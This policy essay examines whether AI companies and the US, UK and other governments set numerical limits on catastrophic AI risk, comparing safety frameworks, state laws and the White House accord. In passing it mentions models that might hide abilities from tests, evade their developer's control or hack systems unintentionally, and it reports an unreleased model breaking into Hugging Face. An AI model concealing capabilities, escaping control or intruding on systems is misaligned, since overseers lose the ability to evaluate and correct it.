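Capability thresholds can be precise. OpenAI defined one level of AI self-improvement as achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This makes it easier to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, but not how dangerous that would be.

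### The case for publishing a guess

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, sharply criticizes this approach. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, although the three spoke only for themselves. The paper reviews the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025. None of the companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described any process for assigning probabilities.

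Besides the missing number, Collman and colleagues object that the companies listed the dangers they could foresee and guarded against each one, which leaves out any they failed to foresee. Tests can also miss an ability that a model has, especially if the model hides it, so a good result shows only the minimum that the model can do. They argue that a company should estimate its total risk, including the chance that its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

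Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that this ignorance does not justify the omission, although a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have. They think a company that has only a guess should publish it, and they point out that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure along with the levels at which it would stop.

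The Forum's brief predates this criticism, but it contains the developers' main defence, that nobody can yet produce reliable estimates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) offers a similar defence. It says the company cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. It instead asks developers to make "a strong argument" for safety, and admits that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

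This defence justifies not giving precise estimates, but it doesn't explain why a company hasn't said how much risk it would accept. A company needs evidence to estimate the chance that a model causes an epidemic, but it can decide how large a chance to accept without any data. If its estimates are poor, it can say that it will act on the top of the range.

Collman and colleagues also claim that developers avoid an honest accounting because it would show their work to be reckless. They admit that they can only guess at the mixture of mistakes, habits and calculation behind the gaps, but the gaps exist whatever the cause.

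### How the baseline moves

Some developers made their limits looser still by judging their own models against other people's. They chose different baselines:

- Meta would count a threshold as crossed only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the baseline was everything else that a wrongdoer could use.
- Google DeepMind assessed its models against those already "widely available". Version 3.0 of its framework also allowed it to justify a release by the small amount of risk added relative to competitors.
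- OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company revised its policy that April. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.
- Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

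A limit on added risk can become lax if its baseline moves. Suppose existing AI models carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and every developer promises to add no more than 10% to the existing risk. If each new model becomes part of the next one's baseline, the permitted total doubles after about eight releases. After 24, it is nearly ten times higher, about 1 in 1,000, even though every developer has kept its promise. If the baseline stayed fixed at the starting level and the 10% covered all releases together, the total could not exceed 1.1 in 10,000.

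Developers have a serious argument for considering rivals' models when deciding whether to release their own. If a cautious company holds back a model while others release equally dangerous ones, the world may gain little safety and lose the cautious company's influence. This is a reason to release a model despite its risk, but it does not make the risk acceptable. A framework that measures only the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose can hide that distinction.

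Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds. The commitments make no exception for what competitors do, so clauses that let a company relax its standards because of a rival are hard to reconcile with them.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's change was the most explicit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version separates what the company plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

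Anthropic says it made the change because total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, and describes the change as preparation for it.

Anthropic took on new disclosure duties in exchange. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, covering the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. If it relies on a comparison with rivals while industry-wide risk is high, it must explain the comparison. If the comparison heavily influences a decision, its board and an outside trust that oversees the company must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear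 evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

Anthropic's policy does not require these reports to give a probability, although its website describes them as documents that "quantify risk". The policy's recommendations on novel biological and chemical weapons do specify a size of harm (an event at least as bad as COVID-19) and a fixed baseline (a world with only the best AI models of 2023). Under these recommendations, developers should show that their models won't make such an attack "significantly more likely". This is closer to a complete statement of acceptable risk than most, but readers could still disagree about "significantly" by a factor of ten or more.

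On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

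Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both events, which included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model to the public with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

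The threshold led a company to stop profitable work and pay for safeguards before anything went wrong with Astra. Still, only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release, and OpenAI itself decided what was sufficient. Outsiders could see that Astra had crossed the threshold, but they had no published limit for judging the remaining risk.

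Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the highest levels the framework described. In May, OpenAI had published a separate framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, but the older policy remained the foundation of its approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

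Google DeepMind had already loosened its framework in 2025. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 dropped the example and referred to "historical rates" instead. The company also removed numerical benchmarks from its cybersecurity thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, or for xAI's decision to replace "would" with "may" throughout its policy. The Seoul signatories had promised to give public reasons when their approaches changed. Anthropic did so when it gave up a much larger commitment.

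### Six other governments

South Korea, Japan, India, Canada, Singapore and Australia signed the AI Seoul Summit statement. For each country, the table shows a main AI text and the form of limit it contains, if any.

| Country | Text | Form of limit |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers must assess and reduce risks |
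| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Principles, for voluntary use |
| Canada | Voluntary code for advanced generative AI (2023) | Duty passed to developers who sign |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) | Principles, for voluntary use |
| Australia | National AI Plan (2025) | None |

South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, is the only one of the six with a technical trigger in law. The trigger determines which developers have duties, but not how much risk may remain after they fulfil those duties. A developer could therefore follow the law's procedures and still release a model that the Seoul ministers would have considered a severe risk.

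Japan's act promotes AI research and use, and relies on guidance and cooperation instead of fines. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its 2025 plan relies mainly on existing laws, with a new safety institute to study the risks. Canada came closer to binding rules, but its proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, leaving the voluntary code. Companies that sign the code agree to assess and reduce foreseeable harms, and they decide for themselves when they have done enough.

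## The United States: no federal limit, and state laws that count deaths and dollars

Nine of the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments were American, so the United States has more direct power over frontier AI than any other country. The federal government publishes safety goals for nuclear plants but has set no limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe. California and New York have come closer by writing a number of deaths into law, though neither has given a probability.

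The table below lists the main federal texts in order. None contains a number of deaths, a probability or a time period, so the table covers only the two parts of the five-part test on which they differ.

| Federal text | Harm it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | Harms of every kind from AI | Organisations choose their own risk tolerance |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Agencies test models |
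| Executive order on advanced AI (2 June 2026) | Cyberattacks | Developers may give the government early access |
| Executive order on terminology (29 September 2026) | None | Agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack systems in unintended ways | Companies fix the problems that they or their auditors find |
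| Super Intelligence Force charter (October 2026) | "SI-enabled threats to our society" | Officials draw up plans and report within 120 days |

### Congress orders an estimate

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on both every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The act does not require anyone to decide how much of that risk the country should accept.

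RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the department, carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis et al., 2024) covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND treated AI largely as something that could make other disasters more likely, though it also considered that AI might disrupt economies and governments or leave humans no longer in charge. Geologists can use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often huge impacts and eruptions happen, but AI has no such record, and RAND described its dangers mostly in words rather than numbers.

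Even a precise estimate would not have given Congress a limit, because the act set no standard for how much risk was acceptable. If RAND had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 over 30 years, one senator could have called that intolerable and another could have called it acceptable in exchange for a cure for cancer.

NIST, the standards agency, left the same gap a month later. Its voluntary AI framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and explicitly does not prescribe one. NIST expected tolerances to differ between organisations and change over time. It advised organisations to follow any tolerance established for their industry, and to define a reasonable one where none existed. A federal limit for frontier AI would therefore fit easily into the framework, but no agency has set one.

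Letting each organisation choose how much risk to accept makes sense for a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, since the bank bears most of the losses. It makes much less sense for the developer of a model that could help start an epidemic, because the developer collects the revenue while strangers bear most of the risk.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

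### Tests without a pass mark

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Most of it is about growth, according to the archived text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to encourage a "try-first" culture in slow-moving industries such as healthcare. It said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

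The administration did take catastrophic risk seriously in parts of the plan. It accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. It assigned testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with developers. It also acknowledged that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to predict and so hard to use where lives are at stake.

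The plan's most concrete safeguard concerns synthetic DNA, which someone making a pathogen might order by mail. Research institutions that receive federal money must buy it only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration wanted to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The rule could reduce the risk of an epidemic however capable AI models are, but it doesn't limit their capabilities.

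The plan provides for testing the models themselves but doesn't set a standard they must pass. If CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through every step of making a known virus, the plan wouldn't require anyone to delay the release, add safeguards or even tell the public. It describes whether and how to release models that anyone can download as "fundamentally up to the developer". Developers can't recall these models once people have copied them, so the plan leaves companies to decide on releases that can't be reversed.

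The administration requested a revision of NIST's framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but it did not request a risk tolerance.

### A secret threshold for hacking

The closest thing to a federal trigger came on 2 June 2026, in an executive order that followed alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a copy of the order, contains a process with four steps:

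1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure this with a classified set of tests.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
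4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The order sets a capability threshold, but only for hacking, so a model that was very good at virology and mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Every step by the developer is voluntary, and the order specifies no action if the tests go badly.

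The government has some reason to keep the tests secret. Published questions could leak into training data, which would make the results meaningless, and they might show attackers which systems are weak. But the NSA could disclose the level that triggers government attention without disclosing the tests, by describing in general terms what a covered model can do. British and American nuclear regulators similarly published their limits without publishing the details of every plant's defences.

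CGTN (2026), the English-language arm of China's state broadcaster, reported that the original draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while companies had pushed for 14. The final figure was a compromise. A longer access period gives defenders more time to repair their software, but none of these figures limits how much risk may remain when it ends.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any requirement for developers to obtain a licence or other permission before releasing a model. Ten days later, the government used another power to take two models off the market.

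### Two models withdrawn, two models returned

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, recounted these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and concluded that the country has a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer in the June order.

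Officials have since made the reviews routine. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages voluntary reviews of new models, and that these have covered the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But in early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to the technology news site The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

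To infer the government's tolerance from these decisions, an outsider would need three facts: how dangerous officials thought the models were on 12 June, how dangerous they thought them on 1 July, and whether danger was the reason for both decisions. None of these is public. At least three different stories fit the same dates (the figures are invented):

- **The models became safer.** Officials put the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 1 in 1,000. Anthropic added safeguards that cut it to 1 in 10,000, and officials were satisfied. The government's tolerance lies somewhere between the two.
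- **The benefits won.** Officials put the chance at 1 in 1,000 throughout, but decided that hospitals and banks needed the models to find their own weaknesses. The government will accept at least 1 in 1,000 for a sufficiently useful model.
- **Nobody estimated a probability.** Officials used the withdrawal to get something else from Anthropic, such as earlier access or better security, and returned the models once they had it. The decisions then say almost nothing about tolerance.

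The last explanation is hard to rule out because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday, describes the temporary ban alongside a Pentagon attempt to label the company's models a security risk. Export-control law also lets officials restrict technology for national security or foreign policy reasons, so a withdrawal under that law does not necessarily mean anyone thought the model was likely to kill people.

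The GPT-5.6 decision has the same problem. It suggests that officials considered a limited release acceptable and an immediate full release unacceptable. Without their risk estimate for either release, an outsider can't tell whether they drew the line at 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

The withdrawals show that the government is willing to stop a release, which most countries have not shown. British regulators had numerical risk limits for chemical sites but rarely used them to close one. American officials have acted on AI without publishing any such limits, so developers can't know in advance what would trigger another ban, and voters can't tell whether officials are being too strict or too lax.

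### The president as the guardrail

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also supported more government oversight.

President Trump replied on 14 September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He added that the administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Newsday reported that he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, argued that limits would help China, and urged critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". A later version of the story, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), reports that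 he called the risks of AI a hoax.

Trump's statement identifies who will decide whether to stop a model, but not how much risk would justify stopping it. The statement is compatible with banning a model that has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and with allowing one that has a 1-in-10 chance. It also makes the safety policy depend on one person, and Trump's successor would inherit the power to stop a model without a standard for using it.

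Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and helps lead its AI task force, has given a more detailed reason for avoiding fixed rules. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it, because those regulations would have unintended consequences. Rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

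Kupor is right about some kinds of rule. A compute threshold can become outdated within a year or two as developers learn to train better models with less computation, and a capability threshold can miss an ability that nobody thought to test. But a limit on risk doesn't depend on how the technology works. "No more than 1 in 100,000 a year" means the same for a model trained in 2026 as for one trained in 2030, even if assessors need different tests to check it. Britain's limit for workers has stayed at 1 in 1,000 since 1988, through many changes in machinery. Kupor's argument supports flexible tests and regular reviews of a limit, but it doesn't explain having no limit.

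### The accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
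2. **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor.** The auditor assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** Its members receive reports from the other three groups and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

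Outside audits improve on the Seoul commitments, under which each company mostly assessed itself. But here the company still sets the standard that auditors check it against. If a developer designs a filter to block 99% of attempts to get help with a pathogen, all four layers can show that it does so without anyone deciding whether the remaining 1% is acceptable.

The accord is also weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments in one respect. Under those commitments, companies promised not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their own thresholds. The accord's four layers include a duty to fix problems but no such promise, which leaves open whether a company could release a model after finding a danger it didn't know how to fix.

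Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but had not named any members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

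Kupor and other officials think the arrangement is stronger than it looks, because directors who ignore a danger that an outside auditor has reported to the board could face severe consequences under securities law. That could well make directors more careful. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, and a company can avoid that by honestly disclosing the danger, whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 10. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its planned stock market listing already warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

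Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the accord. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. It added no safety requirement.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. They will also examine how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers.

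The charter, as quoted by Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, calls for plans to respond to threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to their own advantage, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The task force must therefore balance the danger of too much AI risk against that of too much regulation, but the charter gives no measure for either. Clayton told reporters that "the risk of not being first is high", and rejected a coordinated slowdown.

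The task force could still propose a limit. Its members plan to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Officials could use a consultation this broad to find out how much risk people will tolerate, which existing polls don't measure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, but someone could give that answer because they find a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe unacceptable or because they object to a local data centre.

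The task force is unlikely to settle on a numerical limit by February. The US nuclear regulator took seven years after Three Mile Island to settle its safety goals, even though it already had a method for calculating the risk of a reactor. The task force could more realistically recommend which agency should set a limit and by when.

### California's 50 deaths

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

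The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
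- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This harm threshold is lower than xAI's 100 deaths or OpenAI's thousands. It also includes serious injuries, so an incident with 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would meet it. But it applies to each incident separately, so ten attacks that each killed 40 people would all fall below it unless they also caused enough injuries or damage.

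California also chose an unusually firm baseline. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Developers therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one, and the baseline doesn't rise as new models are released.

A large developer has five main duties under the act:

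- Publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk.
- Send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

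The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. California's law defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could publish an assessment giving its new model a 5% chance of killing thousands of people, release the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53 if its framework allowed this. Other laws might still apply, particularly if someone sued after a disaster.

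The duty to follow the framework makes vague wording safer for companies. A company that promises to stop at a clear limit can be fined if it doesn't, but if it promises only that it "may consider" stopping, it is much harder to show that it broke its promise. Public criticism may push companies toward clearer wording.

### The ban that New York passed and then dropped

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

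| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Words in place of a probability | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | No | Yes | No |
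| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

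California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators in both states therefore voted for a rule under which some level of risk would have stopped a release. Both governors kept that rule out of law but accepted a duty to publish.

American courts have a rough method for deciding what is "unreasonable", although the word would not have set a numerical limit. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If the precaution costs less, it is negligent not to take it. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but developers and juries could have used it as a starting point. It resembles Britain's ALARP rule, but it has no upper limit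 on risk and doesn't give extra weight to safety.

### Two hard cases

Suppose two models could each help someone release a pathogen. In the coming year, one has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak that kills 40 people, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion.

| | 1% chance of 40 deaths | One-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 0.4 | 1,000 |
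| Large enough for California's definition? | Only if at least 11 other people are seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion | Yes |
| "Foreseeable and material"? | Doesn't matter if the harm is too small | Unclear |
| British limit for large accidents, extended in a straight line | 40 times too high | 100,000 times too high |

SB 53's threshold depends only on the size of the harm. If the smaller outbreak killed 40 people and injured fewer than 11, no developer would have to assess the risk beforehand, even if the chance were 50% instead of 1%. Britain's limit allows an accident with 40 or more deaths at any one site only once in 4,000 years. A chemical plant with a 1% yearly chance of killing 40 people would be far over that limit, but the same risk from an AI model might not count as catastrophic in California.

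Whether the pandemic case counts under SB 53 depends on the meaning of "material", which the law doesn't define. One lawyer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to be material, since people ignore risks of that size every day. Another could cite *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case in which the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. On that reading, an average of 1,000 deaths a year would make the risk material.

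The second lawyer has the better argument, because the act's purpose is to address catastrophes, and the worst ones will often be unlikely. But a developer deciding what to put in its framework can't be sure that a court would agree. A state could settle this by specifying that any risk counts if its probability multiplied by the number of deaths exceeds a stated figure, or by publishing an F-N line.

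The pandemic wouldn't exceed a limit on individual risk either, since each person's chance of being killed would be only about 1 in 8 million.

New York's original act would have handled the pandemic better because it used the word "unreasonable". The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so Hand's formula would justify spending about $13 billion a year to eliminate the risk. A developer that released the model without taking a $1 billion precaution would probably have broken the law. For the 40-death outbreak, the formula would justify spending only about $5 million, but the original act wouldn't have applied unless deaths and injuries together reached 100 or damage reached $1 billion.

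### Whether the state laws will last

The Trump administration wants a single national policy to replace differing state rules. Its 2025 Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan didn't say whether a law like SB 53 would count as burdensome or prudent.

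That December, Trump signed an order that went further. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives its purpose as promoting American security and "dominance across many domains". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection for American AI innovation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that December.

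An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress can override one, or a court can strike it down, for instance for interfering too much with trade between states. Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to Curi, the administration was still trying in October 2026 to coordinate its existing efforts without new legislation. Meanwhile, companies have been complying with the California law, as OpenAI did with its separate framework in May.

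A federal law could improve on both state laws by setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, which neither does, and requiring developers to stop when a model exceeds it. It could also override the state laws without replacing them, and the United States would then lose its only legal thresholds for how many deaths or how much damage counts as an AI catastrophe.

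## The United Kingdom: a principle of human control, without a threshold

The British government began asking AI companies to publish safety policies in 2023, but it has never published its own limit on catastrophic risk. Britain has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 deaths, and no law specifically for frontier AI. The government's strongest statement came in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

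### Five principles and a promised law

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI, covering safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields and proposed no new AI law. A medical regulator can turn "safety" into specific tests for a diagnostic tool. But no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen, so nobody had the job of deciding how safe such a model had to be.

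That October, just before the Bletchley summit, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which encouraged frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. It also suggested that each company choose its risk thresholds in advance, which became the central idea of the Seoul commitments.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models. By October 2026 it had not introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

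The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mostly about growth. Its author, the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended that the government increase the computing power available to public researchers at least 20-fold by 2030. He set no comparable target for safety. In a parliamentary speech republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2026), an opposition peer praised the proposal to strengthen the government's AI Safety Institute "in a way that does not impede growth". That condition limits how much safety work may slow growth, without stating how much risk is acceptable.

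### A tester that cannot stop a release

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test models before and after release. They work inside government but are not regulators, so they rely on companies for access and can't make a company delay or change a model.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, challenged the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about this in July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to test models before release. Britain had nonetheless gained early access to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI by building expertise that the companies valued. Maynard pointed out that the institute had been unable to verify the final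 safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models after a shortened test. Narayan disputed that the testing had been inadequate, but did not rule out legislating later.

Voluntary access could produce better tests than a legal right of access, since a company forced to cooperate might do the minimum. But even perfect tests can't show whether a model's risk is acceptable without a threshold to compare the results with. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's January answer to a written question on whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. He replied that his department set no thresholds in areas that belonged to other departments, and that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence handled chemical, biological and nuclear risks.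 He did not say whether any of them had set a threshold. If a secret one exists, it may guide officials, but developers can't design models to meet it.

In July, Narayan also agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop American companies from releasing their models. It could not stop capable Chinese models either, and many of those are free to download. He wanted the country to prepare for "resilience and hardness against these risks, rather than total containment".

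Governments set limits even for hazards they can't stop. This weakens what is probably the best argument for Britain not having a threshold, that a limit on something built abroad seems pointless. The Dutch government can't prevent storms, yet since 2017 Dutch law has aimed to keep the yearly risk of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind a dyke. Engineers use that figure to decide how strong the dykes must be. A British limit for AI could similarly help ministers decide how much to spend on vaccines, DNA screening and cyber defences. Britain also has some power over the models themselves. It could restrict their sale in the country, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

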